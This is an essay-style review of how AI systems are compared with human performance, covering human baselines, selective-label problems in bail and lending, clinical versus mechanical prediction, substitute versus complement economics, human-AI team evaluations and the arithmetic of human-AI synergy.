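In 2025, Wei and others reviewed human baselines in AI evaluation and called for more rigorous ones. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, including Wei, 2026) summarises the faults the review found: small samples of whoever was easiest to recruit, different test questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty. If these were corrected, each benchmark would still have its own human score, but readers would know how far to trust it. A reader in 2015 would have seen that the human figure of 5.1% came from one person and had a margin of error several times larger than the program's lead.

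Some of this requires developers only to disclose how they measured human performance. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, asks developers to state the number of human participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. Developers also have to report any differences between the human and AI tests. If they have no human baseline, they should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible.

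Romero and colleagues go further and propose common scales for people and machines. They rate each test question on 18 dimensions of ability and knowledge, then estimate the share *p* of the world's population that would answer it correctly. The question's level is

*L* = −log<sub>*B*</sub>(*p*)

where *B* is the base of the scale. If *B* is 10, one person in ten can answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred can answer a level 2 question. A question that half of a class of graduate students get right would be at level 0.3 if the students stood for everyone. If only 2% of the world's population could answer it, its level is 1.7. "Human-level" would then mean much the same thing on every benchmark, which it does not at present.

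Estimating *p* is difficult because nobody has given these tests to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues give a language model a description of a group that took a test, along with the group's score, and ask it to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked the method by using the results of subgroups to predict the results of whole samples, and their best versions made only small errors. But everyone in those samples had taken the tests, so the check gives weaker support for estimates about people who never take them.

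*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind framework by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), proposes recruiting a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. People and systems would get the same instructions and tools. Researchers would report what percentage of the sample a system outperforms on each of ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition. A system might outperform 95% of adults at reasoning and 20% at learning, and nobody could average those results into a single claim that it is human-level.

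A representative sample of adults suits questions about general ability, but it would set a low standard for specialist work. Most adults would have done much worse on ImageNet than either of the two trained labelers, so by that standard programs would have "surpassed humans" years earlier. A hospital wants to know how an X-ray program compares with its radiologists, and it learns little from comparing the program with adults who finished school. Burnell and colleagues accept that testing a system's faculties cannot replace testing it in the setting where people will use it.

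### Why a hospital might still say no

Ng argues in *AI Versus Human-Level Performance* that safety, bias and rare classes also matter. His objection would still apply if the program beat the hospital's own radiologists on a fair test with biopsies as the answer key. Rare diseases make up so few cases that the program could miss all of them and still score higher overall.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have a rare tumour. The radiologists miss 4 of the tumours and misread 66 of the other patients' images, so they are right 93% of the time. The program misses 12 tumours and misreads 38 of the other images, so it is right 95% of the time. It misreads 28 fewer of the other images but misses 8 more tumours. If missing a tumour does more than 3.5 times as much harm as misreading another patient's image, the hospital is better off with its radiologists. For most tumours the ratio is surely much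 higher.

The program could also be biased, with its errors falling mostly on one group of patients, such as women or people whose scans came from an older machine, even if it outperformed people on average. The hospital will find this hard to check. If one patient in fifty has the tumour, it needs about 5,000 patients to see 100 cases, and many more to get separate figures for each group.

Ng's doubt that a program can beat people on these other factors seems too strong as a general claim. A program could in principle miss fewer rare tumours than radiologists do, and enough data would show it. His example does establish that the hospital has to decide how much each kind of error matters before it compares scores.

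### Where an outcome supplies the answer

It still makes sense to aim beyond human performance when results can be checked against something other than human opinion. A program that learns from one factory inspector's opinions about scratches, and is scored against them, can do no better than reproduce them. But a chess program learns from winning and losing, so it isn't limited to the moves that grandmasters would choose. A lender eventually finds out who repaid, and can check a program's predictions against that. A program that checks formally written proofs accepts or rejects each one by fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it.

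Human errors on these tasks also harm people. If radiologists give 8% of patients a wrong diagnosis and a program can reduce that to 6% without making more serious mistakes, a hospital that sees 10,000 patients could spare 200 of them a wrong diagnosis. Engineers who stop once the program matches the radiologists would leave those 200 errors uncorrected. The same reasoning applies to driverless cars, where crashes are the outcome to measure.

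Psychologists compared people with formulas on such tasks long before machine learning became common. The clinical psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on the subject in 1954. According to *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, he reviewed twenty studies on predicting outcomes such as academic performance and parole violations, and found that statistical methods consistently did better than skilled people. Many clinicians reacted with hostility and disbelief.

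In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl compare two methods of prediction. In the clinical method, a person considers the information about a case and perhaps discusses it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the information into a prediction. Across 136 studies, they found that the mechanical method was almost always at least as good as the clinical one.

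The main meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), pooled the results of studies of human health and behaviour that compared the two methods, and found mechanical prediction about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the clinical method in 6% to 16%, with the two roughly equal in the rest. The result did not depend on the judges' experience or the kind of judgment. Clinicians did relatively worse when the information included an interview, which counts against the view that meeting someone in person gives the human judge an advantage.

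Later work has mostly also found that algorithms predict better than people, though the advantage can be small. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* mentions a survey of psychology, medicine, forensics and finance that put it at 0.12 standard deviations, and researchers conventionally call even 0.2 small. The evidence on crime is fairly solid. In *Are risk assessment tools more accurate than unstructured judgments*, Viljoen, Goossens and colleagues (2025) published their analysis plan in advance and pooled 31 studies containing 45,673 judgments about whether people would offend. The tools predicted violent, sexual and general offending significantly better than people did, and the result held after they allowed for weaknesses in the studies.

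Results look different in medicine. In *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) reviewed 41 studies that compared doctors with statistical models at predicting patients' outcomes. They compared discrimination, which is how well a forecaster ranks patients by risk. It is usually measured as the chance that a patient who goes on to have the bad outcome gets a higher risk score than one who does not, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The median was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference.

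The models were better calibrated, meaning that about 20% of the patients they gave a 20% risk had the bad outcome. But only four studies compared calibration, and 39 of the 41 studies in the review had a high risk of bias. It would be rash to conclude from these studies that doctors are as good as models, but they are a good reason not to assume that any formula will beat any doctor.

A formula can predict poorly. COMPAS is a commercial program that scores defendants' risk from more than 130 undisclosed variables, and American courts have consulted it about more than a million people. *Psychological AI* reports that COMPAS's predictions were no more accurate than those of low-paid online workers with little or no experience of the task. The research since Meehl gives reason to expect that a well-built formula will equal or beat expert judgment on many prediction tasks, but someone still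 has to test each formula.

### When nobody sees the outcome

Testing a new system is hard in settings such as bail, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The court finds out whether the defendant would appear for trial only if the judge releases him. This is the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains that it arises because the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve.

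Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 70 fail to appear in court. A program would also release 700. The judge released 600 of them, and 48 of those failed to appear. She kept the other 100 in jail. If all 100 would have appeared, the program's failure rate is 48 in 700, or 6.9%, well below the judge's 10%. If none would have, it is 148 in 700, or 21.1%. The program is better than the judge only if fewer than 22 of the 100 would have failed to appear, and its builders can't learn that number from court records, no matter how many years of records they collect.

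The builders could assume that the 100 would have behaved like released defendants with similar files. That assumption fails if the judge jailed them because of something she noticed in the courtroom that wasn't in the file. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) discusses methods for filling in missing outcomes and says that identifying which labels are indeterminate takes expert knowledge. It also cites a study of New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 that suggested bail decisions could improve, and a large randomised trial in which giving judges risk scores had little effect on whom they detained. A program that predicts better than judges may therefore change little if it only advises them.

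Lenders have the same problem with applicants they turn down. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that tests of lending programs on approved applicants give a misleading picture of how accurate and fair those programs would be for all applicants. A lender can get the missing data by lending to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, seeing who repays, and accepting the losses, but a court that released defendants at random would put other people's safety at risk.

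Medical imaging has the same problem. Doctors mostly order biopsies for patients whose images already look suspicious, so a tumour that every radiologist missed may never be labelled as one in the test data. If the program flags it, the test may count that as a false alarm. A hospital that wants to know whether a program detects tumours its radiologists miss will therefore have to follow up some of the patients the radiologists sent home.

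### The argument for specialised superhuman systems

Some researchers think the whole field should aim to exceed human performance. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, object to artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a goal when it means a machine that can do whatever people can. They instead propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which could learn to exceed people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how fast it learns new tasks.

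Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is itself specialised. In their view, evolution made people good at what survival required, and people mistake this for generality because they cannot see their own blind spots. By this reasoning, Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best human chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, because ordinary computer programs play far better. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that resources are limited, so a system that devotes all its capacity to one task should do better at it than one that spreads the same capacity over many. Training on several tasks at once can also make a system worse at each. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved predictions of protein shapes by concentrating on that problem. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry could compete with it.

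Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In his view, brains are extremely general because they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both claims could be true, but an engineer does not need to choose between them. A hospital needs only certain problems solved, and whether human intelligence counts as general doesn't affect whether a program should find more tumours than radiologists do.

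A more important question is whether specialized systems outperform general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem is a good objection to a machine that is supposed to excel at everything, but a much weaker objection to one built for the tasks people care about, because those tasks share a great deal of structure. General-purpose language models have done very well on specialist tests. Romero and colleagues report that leading models score 85% to 88% on a set of doctoral-level science questions on which experts in the subject average about 70%.

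Goldfeder and colleagues could answer that many of these models are specialists internally, because they handle different questions with different parts. They say that a general system could match a specialist if it "internally recovers specialization". But if that counts as specialization, it is hard to imagine a successful general system that would be evidence against their view. A buyer would care whether a separate program for each task outperforms one program for all of them, and AlphaFold alone cannot establish that it does.

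The proposal also raises the problem of baselines again. Goldfeder and colleagues warn against tying benchmarks to human scores, but their own definition requires a system to exceed humans, and somebody has to decide which humans. They also leave open what makes a task useful, saying that the choice hardly affects their argument. That may be fair for a research agenda, but what counts as useful is the main question for the hospital, because its choice between the program and the radiologists depended on how much worse it is to miss a tumour than to make some other mistake.

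The case for exceeding human performance is most convincing in fields such as chess and protein structure, where an independent result shows who was right and expert opinion doesn't determine the answer. In such fields, human-level performance is only a stage in a good system's improvement. Specialisation is one way to get past it, and engineers can find out whether it is the best way by testing specialised systems against general ones.

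### When to match, raise or beat people

Builders should aim to exceed human performance when an outcome determines whether an answer is right. To show that a program has done so, they need outcomes for the cases where it and people disagree, and they have to weigh errors by the harm they cause. Nobody should claim the program is better until those outcomes are available. When a judge keeps defendants in jail, for example, no one can observe what they would have done if released.

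Some answers are right because people have agreed on a rule, such as when a scratch counts as a defect or how to spell "um" in a transcript. In these cases, the builder should raise human-level performance before trying to exceed it, because a model that beats people early may only be following their most common habit.

If the right answer is whatever people think or want, a program can do no better than match them. For example, a program that predicts whether readers will find a remark rude can only be judged against the readers' own reactions, so where they disagree, it should predict what share will find it rude.

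Many jobs contain more than one kind of task. The phone factory should try to measure scratches better than its inspectors do, but it should get the inspectors to agree on how wide a scratch has to be before they reject a phone.

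## Whether to build systems that outperform people or work with them

Some researchers think that beating people is the wrong aim even where a program can. Miao and Liu (2022), in *Rethinking human-in-the-loop for artificial augmented intelligence*, write that they pursued human-level performance for a long time before concluding that the goal sets people and machines against each other. They build programs that recognise wildlife in photographs from automatic cameras. New species keep turning up, so people have to label them however well the program did on its last test. Miao and Liu therefore measure how much human effort the program saves. On photographs from a national park in Mozambique, the program was confident about 72% and passed the rest to people. It was right about 90% of those it kept.

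Students and citizen scientists had labelled such photographs, so saving their effort threatened few jobs. When a system saves effort for an inspector in a phone factory, the factory may pay her for fewer hours, but the result still counts as a success if success is measured by effort saved.

### The case for testing teams

Kulveit and colleagues direct their objection at the whole field. Their position paper, which they presented in 2026 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, rests on four premises:

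1. Benchmarks steer AI research.
2. Most benchmarks compare a system working alone with a person working alone.
3. This comparison favours systems that substitute for human labour over systems that complement it.
4. Substitutes can displace workers, lower wages and increase inequality, and may eventually leave people with little power. Complements tend to raise wages and employment.

They conclude that researchers should shift their attention to testing teams of people and AI systems.

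Advocates of systems that work with people also have an argument that doesn't depend on economics. A system tested alone rarely gets credit for asking a clarifying question, admitting uncertainty or helping a user learn, so it can score very well and still be hard to work with. Researchers already test people and systems together when they are worried about misuse. To study whether a chatbot could help somebody make a biological weapon, they measure what the person can do with the chatbot, because testing the chatbot alone would understate the danger.

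Kulveit and colleagues would keep solo tests as the first of three tiers, since these tests screen for basic abilities quickly and cheaply. In the second tier, developers would try out different designs on simulated users. In the third, they would test with real people, mainly when a system is close to release.

One proposed first study would use real issues from open-source projects on GitHub, such as bugs that users have reported. Some issues would go to a programmer alone, some to an AI system alone, and others to a programmer and a system working together, either in real time or by taking turns, as when the system writes a fix and the programmer revises it later. Researchers would record how many issues each arrangement resolved, how good the code was and how long it took. They would also check whether programmers were right to accept or override the system's suggestions, and test how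 well they worked without help before and after using it. That last test could reveal whether programmers become worse at fixing bugs themselves, even if the system helps them resolve issues.

Kulveit and colleagues concede that self-driving cars need thorough testing on their own, but add that the cars still operate among people, including other drivers, operators who monitor fleets, and drivers who must take over when the system reaches its limits. But sharing a road with a driverless taxi doesn't make anyone its teammate, and the taxi has still replaced its driver. If driverless taxis crash less often, passengers benefit from the replacement. The example is therefore also a problem for the economic argument, because there may be jobs in which the public should want a substitute.

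### Substitutes and complements

A machine is a substitute for labour if it lowers the value of an extra hour of human work, and a complement if it raises that value. Suppose an inspector checks 100 phones an hour and each check is worth 30 cents to the factory. Her hour is worth up to $30. If a program can do the whole check for 5 cents, the factory can get the same 100 checks for $5, so it has no reason to pay her more than $5 an hour. Now suppose the program only highlights marks, at the same price per phone, and the inspector still has to judge them but can check 300 phones an hour. Her checks are then worth $90 an hour and the program costs $15, so her hour is worth up to $75.

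An inspector who gets more done with the help of a program may still not get a raise. If a factory that makes 300 phones an hour used to need three inspectors and now needs one, three people are competing for one job and are in a weak position to ask for more money. The same program complements the inspector who stays and substitutes for the two who leave. All three would keep their jobs if the factory sold three times as many phones, and such growth does sometimes happen. *The Turing Trap* (Brynjolfsson, 2022) gives the example of jet engines, which let each pilot carry passengers much further in an hour. Demand for air travel grew so much that airlines employed more pilots.

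Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, is mainly concerned with bargaining power. Workers whose knowledge a company needs can insist on a share of its earnings and a say in its decisions. They lose that power once the company owns a machine that can do their work. A fully automated economy could in principle share its wealth widely, but people who lived on their share would have little leverage if the machines' owners decided to keep more. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to test whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation.

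Brynjolfsson also argues that augmentation creates more value in the long run. If an inventor in ancient Greece had automated all the work of his day, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure and plenty of the goods they already made, but nothing like modern living standards or health. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services. This is a good argument against building machines that only imitate people, but a much weaker one against machines that outperform them. He says that reaching superhuman performance in new areas is often easier than matching ordinary human skills, and can be more valuable. AlphaFold's predictions of protein shapes would be a success by his standard, even though the program makes them by itself.

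Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, apply this thinking to benchmarks. They propose "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. The project's web page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, treats a team's performance *Y* like the output of a factory:

*Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*)

where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the number of minutes a person spends. Researchers would report the scores of the person alone, *f*(0, *L*), the system alone, *f*(*K*, 0), and the two together. They would also report how much the score rises with one more minute of human time.

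The proposals have different aims. According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson want an economy in which human labour stays relevant. Kulveit and colleagues share that concern but also expect team tests to produce AI systems with better social abilities, which would be worth having even if they had no effect on wages.

### Whether benchmarks decide what companies build

Benchmarks plausibly influence researchers, who need some way to show that a new method works. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, by Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, compares benchmarks to natural selection and argues that when one rule of selection dominates, ideas that do not fit it cannot survive. But the influence of benchmarks is hard to separate from that of customers. Models improved quickly on the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, for example, but AI companies sell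 programming systems and would have wanted better ones even without the benchmark.

Brynjolfsson's own account suggests that benchmarks are only part of the cause. Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown the task is possible. Managers find it simpler to replace a worker with a machine than to redesign the business, and wages are the largest cost in almost every company's budget. American tax law also favours capital: in 2021, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains. These pressures would remain even if every benchmark tested teams of people and machines.

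Kulveit and colleagues reply that economists usually explain the direction of technology by prices and policy, and seldom look at how leaderboards and publication norms affect research. That is a fair reason to study benchmarks and perhaps to change them, but it gives much less reason to expect that changing them would do much for wages.

### Whether a good assistant becomes a replacement

Testing how well AI models work in a team would do little for workers if the best assistant were always the best replacement too. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) compared the two roles on seven realistic work tasks. Each AI model first did the job itself, then wrote advice for a weaker model that did the job. A panel of AI judges compared the results without knowing which was which. The models' rankings in the two roles were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven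 tasks the model that was best at doing the work was not the best adviser. On three tasks, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the models.

The skills do seem to differ, but the "worker" in this study was another model. A person can ignore bad advice or ask what it means. There is also evidence that general progress in AI makes people faster, even when developers aren't trying to build a better assistant. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* describes experiments that randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of computing power. It attributes about 56% of the time saved to greater computing power, and the rest to better algorithms and users' growing skill.

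A team test can also reward a system that makes its human partner less useful. Suppose that a person and two models get these scores on a task:

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 40 | 40 |
| Model alone | 70 | 88 |
| Person and model together | 80 | 90 |
| Points the person adds to the model | 10 | 2 |

The newer model wins on a leaderboard of human-AI teams, but it gives an employer less reason to keep the person. Ranking models by how much the person adds would be worse, because a developer could win by making a model that performs badly on its own. Haupt and Brynjolfsson's plan to report all the scores separately would at least make the problem visible, and the GitHub study would do the same by including an AI system working alone.

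The simulated users in Kulveit and colleagues' second tier, which developers would train on records of people working with AI systems, pose their own risk. If a simulated programmer ever contributed as much to a team as a real one, a company could connect it to the assistant and do without the human programmer. Kulveit and colleagues point out that current simulations probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness and emotions, so real participants should still do the final tests. Those traits matter for testing, but few employers would pay extra for a simulated programmer that had them.

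### The cost of team tests

Developers can run an automated benchmark on every new version of a model, but a test with people takes much longer. Suppose programmers resolve 70% of issues with one assistant and 75% with another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 1,250 attempts with each assistant. At an hour per attempt, the comparison would take about 2,500 hours of programmers' time, and both assistants might be out of date before it was finished.

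Kulveit and colleagues suggest sharing test platforms and recruiting participants through crowd-work services. They note that companies already recruit patients for clinical trials on a large scale, and that LMArena, a popular leaderboard, relies on votes from the public. The LMArena precedent is weaker than it looks, because its voters compare answers rather than finish a job with the model's help.

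Results will also vary with the people who take part, and an assistant that suits experts could easily come last in a study of beginners. If each programmer works with both assistants, differences in general ability partly cancel out, and the researchers need fewer attempts. Kulveit and colleagues consider skill at working with AI a particularly important difference between participants, and suggest learning to measure it as a good first step.

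These difficulties make team tests a poor replacement for routine benchmarks, but they are manageable for a system that is about to reach millions of people. Few team tests exist. The Stanford page lists Haupt and Brynjolfsson's own centaur evaluations as in preparation.

### How people use AI now

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, regularly publishes data on how people use it. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user hands over a task with little further input, as in "translate this document", or only sends back corrections. It counts a conversation as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something or tries to learn from it.

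Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report classified 52% of conversations on its chat service in November 2025 as augmentation, up from 47% in the previous report, and 45% as automation, down from 49%. Augmentation had reached 53% by February 2026, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Companies had competed for years on benchmarks that test models working alone, but people still used the assistant collaboratively about half the time.

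eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reported that, in an earlier edition of the data, nearly eight in ten interactions with Claude through businesses' own software were automated. Anthropic's *Economic Index report: Learning curves* (2026) found that this share had since fallen sharply, though PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified. *Learning curves* also found that programming tasks were moving from collaborative chats to more automated business workflows, so assistance seems to be turning into automation, at least for programming.

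The product around a model also has a large effect on whether the model assists people or replaces them. Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report compared ordinary chats with Claude Code, a tool that can work through long tasks by itself. A typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while a typical Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human request. Users delegated more in Claude Code even when the model was the same. A benchmark that scores only the model, with or without a human partner, would miss much of this effect.

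None of these figures measures the effect on jobs. If a shopkeeper asks Claude to translate a leaflet she would never have paid someone to translate, that counts as automation, although no translator has lost work. If she spends an hour designing the leaflet with Claude instead of hiring a designer, that counts as augmentation.

Evidence on hiring is more direct. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that employees produced more code, sales and contracts per person as they adopted AI agents, while the company hired for a smaller share of junior technical positions. *Working with AI* (Anthropic, 2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Anthropic was studying itself and its own customers, so other employers may differ. Still, both results look like the factory that needs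 one inspector instead of three, except that the people who lose out are job applicants.

### Value to society overall

In *Choose the Right Point On the Automation Spectrum*, Ng responds to people who want AI to assist workers but never replace them, writing that "we should try to create value for society overall". He argues that automation can create jobs as well as destroy them, just as taxis created jobs for taxi drivers. He also asks builders to consider other people's livelihoods and to create value that is widely and fairly shared.

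This standard seems right. It allows for a driverless taxi that saves lives, and it lets builders treat different parts of a job differently, as many users want. In a survey Anthropic launched in April 2026, with about 9,700 Claude users in the final sample, over half hoped to collaborate with AI on meaningful work, and just over half hoped it would automate the tedious parts. Brynjolfsson's view is closer to Ng's than it appears from the slogans. He thinks both kinds of AI can be enormously beneficial and wants to remove the excess incentives for automation. He prefers broad tax and training policies to rules about particular technologies because it can be hard in practice to tell substitutes from complements.

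Ng's letter doesn't give builders a way to tell whether automation has created value overall, and profit is an unreliable guide. Suppose an inspector costs a factory $30 an hour, including $8 in tax, and a machine that does the same work costs $25 an hour to make and run, with no comparable tax. The factory saves $5 an hour by replacing her, but the government loses $8. Society is $3 an hour worse off if the inspector values her free time as much as her lost pay, and even worse off if she values it less.

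Total output can also be a misleading measure. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Misuse Dossier And 2030 Economic Model* (2026) describes a group of economists' three scenarios for the American economy, which the economists stress are not forecasts. In the most extreme, AI automates about half of all cognitive work, and by 2030 the economy is 32.4% larger than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45.2%. Since 45.2% of 132.4 is just under 60, workers as a group would earn slightly less than they would have without AI, and the owners of capital would receive the entire gain. To share the gain, the economists suggest transfers worth about 9% of the economy each year, which they say would be unprecedented. Brynjolfsson worries that workers who were no longer needed would have no way to insist on such transfers.

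## When a person and a system together do better than either alone

Workers have more leverage when their employer gets better results with them than without them. Once a system outperforms the worker, that depends on synergy. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define it in terms of loss, a measure of how much error each one makes on the same cases:

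*L*<sub>pair</sub> < min(*L*<sub>person</sub>, *L*<sub>system</sub>)

If the person gets 20% of cases wrong and the system gets 10% wrong, the pair has to get fewer than 10% wrong.

### What synergy requires

A person and a system can together outperform the better of the two only if the weaker one is sometimes right when the better one is wrong. This can happen because they make different mistakes with the same information, or because one has information the other lacks. They also need some way to tell which one is right when they disagree.

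Suppose a person and a system each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The system gets 900 right and the person gets 800 right. Their errors are independent, so she is equally likely to be wrong whether or not the system is. She then sees the system's answers and makes the final decision. Where they agree, she keeps the answer. Where they disagree, she overrides the system half the time when she is right and one time in nine when the system is right. The table shows the result, and what happens if the builders raise the system's accuracy to 99% while she behaves as before.

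| | System 90% right | System 99% right |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 792 |
| Only the system right | 180 | 198 |
| Only the person right | 80 | 8 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 2 |
| Answers she corrects | 40 | 4 |
| Answers she spoils | 20 | 22 |
| Pair right | 920 (92%) | 972 (97.2%) |

She adds 20 right answers when working with the first system but removes 18 when working with the second. The pair is more accurate with the second system, but the factory or hospital would now get better results by using that system alone. Her skill and the way she treats disagreements haven't changed, but the better system leaves only 8 errors for her to correct and 198 right answers she could spoil.

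If the system's accuracy is *a*, the person's is *h*, and she corrects a share *c* and spoils a share *s* of the relevant answers, the pair's accuracy is

*a* + *c* *h*(1 − *a*) − *s* *a*(1 − *h*)

With the figures above, she stops helping once the system is about 94.7% accurate. To help a 99% accurate system, she would have to correct 4 of its errors while spoiling fewer than 4 of its 198 right answers.

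The example also depends on the errors being independent. If the person's 200 errors had included all 100 of the first system's, she could not have corrected any of them, and the pair could not have done better than 90%. If she had been right on all 100 of those cases, someone who always chose the right answer when the two disagreed could have scored 100%.

Knowing how accurate the person and the system are overall isn't enough to tell when to believe one over the other. When the person and the first system disagree, the system is right 180 times out of 260, or 69% of the time. Someone who knew nothing else should side with the system every time, and the pair would then score the same as the system alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) cites a general proof by Peng and others that rules based only on overall accuracy can't normally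 produce synergy.

Comparing the person's and the system's confidence in each case can help them decide whose answer to follow. Campagner and colleagues describe a Bayesian framework by Steyvers and colleagues (2022) for modelling and combining the predictions of people and AI systems. In its simplest form, the Bayesian approach converts each prediction into odds and multiplies them. If the system gives a 60% probability that a mark on a blurred photograph is a scratch, its odds are 1.5 to 1 that it is. If the inspector is 80% sure that it isn't, her odds are 4 to 1 that it isn't. Assuming that their errors are independent, that each one's confidence matches how often they are right, and that scratches and harmless marks are equally common, there is a 73% chance that the inspector is right. The pair should therefore follow her judgment in this case, even though the system is more accurate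 overall.

Donahue and colleagues (2022) studied pairs that combine their judgments by weighted averages, and worked out when such a pair cannot do better than its better member. To see why the weights matter, suppose a system gets 2% of clear photographs and 18% of blurred ones wrong, while an inspector gets 10% of both wrong. If half the photographs are blurred, each has an overall error rate of 10%. A pair that follows each of them half the time, whatever the photograph, also has an error rate of 10%. A pair that follows the system on clear photographs and the inspector on blurred ones has an error rate of 6%.

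Ferrario and colleagues think that synergy is a poor standard to use by itself. Researchers can measure it only once they know the right answers, so it doesn't help a doctor decide whom to believe about a particular patient. Two poor performers can achieve it by doing only slightly better together. An average gain can also hide losses for one group of patients. The definition also doesn't account for the resources required. In the example with the 90% system, the person reads 1,000 cases to add 20 right answers. At three minutes a case, each extra right answer takes two and a half hours of her time. That might be worthwhile for a hospital looking for tumours, but hardly for a phone factory looking for scratches.

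### Corrections and spoiled answers in seven clinical studies

If a system is more accurate than a person, and the pair keeps every answer on which they agree, they do better together than either alone as long as the person corrects more of the system's answers than she spoils. Campagner and colleagues prove this and look at seven studies in which doctors gave a diagnosis, saw an AI system's answer and made a final decision. In five of the studies, the AI was simulated.

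| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctors rightly rejected the AI's answer | Doctors wrongly rejected the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Risk of bleeding in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Lesions in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
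| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |

The last two columns count cases in which the doctors kept their first answer when the AI disagreed. In the four studies without synergy, they were wrong to do so more often than they were right. In the three with synergy, they were right more often than wrong, and they were also at least slightly more accurate than the AI to begin with.

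Campagner and colleagues call the failures a "dominance trap" and suggest that a much stronger system can discourage people from correcting it, but their own counts point to a different explanation. In the knee study, the doctors kept their right answer in 202 of the 223 cases where only they were right, so they reliably corrected the AI. But they also kept their wrong answer in 238 of the 284 cases where only the AI was right. They seem to have held on to their first answer almost regardless of the AI's, perhaps because they had already committed to it. In the study of colorectal lesions, doctors were much more willing to change their minds, and kept their wrong answer in only 251 of the 1,078 cases where only the AI was right.

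### What the experiments show on average

A few studies from one field can't show how common synergy is. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found augmentation without synergy on average, covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the person alone, the system alone and the two together. Some experiments had several conditions, so the full set yielded 370 comparisons.

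The experiments measured different things, such as accuracy, speed and quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted every result to Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (mean score of the pair − mean score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation, pooled across the two groups, measures how much scores vary. *J*, a number slightly below 1, corrects for the tendency of small experiments to exaggerate differences. If a test's scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a *g* of 0.5 means the pair scored about 5 points higher.

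Pairs did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64, which is a fairly large improvement. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with a *g* of −0.23, or about 2 points lower on that test. This second comparison slightly understates the pairs' performance, because the better of two noisy scores tends to be a little too high. The results also differed greatly between two groups of experiments. When the person was better alone, the pair beat both members, with a *g* of 0.46, but when the system was better alone, the pair did worse than the system, with a *g* of −0.54.

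Vaccaro and colleagues describe a research team that ran the same experiment on different tasks with equally accurate systems. People had to identify birds in one task and spot fake hotel reviews in another.

| | Birds | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 81% | 55% |
| System alone | 73% | 73% |
| Together | 90% | 69% |
| Best possible if errors are independent | 95% | 88% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The last row, calculated from the accuracies, fits this explanation. If errors were independent, there was plenty of room for synergy on the hotel reviews too, but people who did barely better than chance had little idea which of the system's answers to reject.

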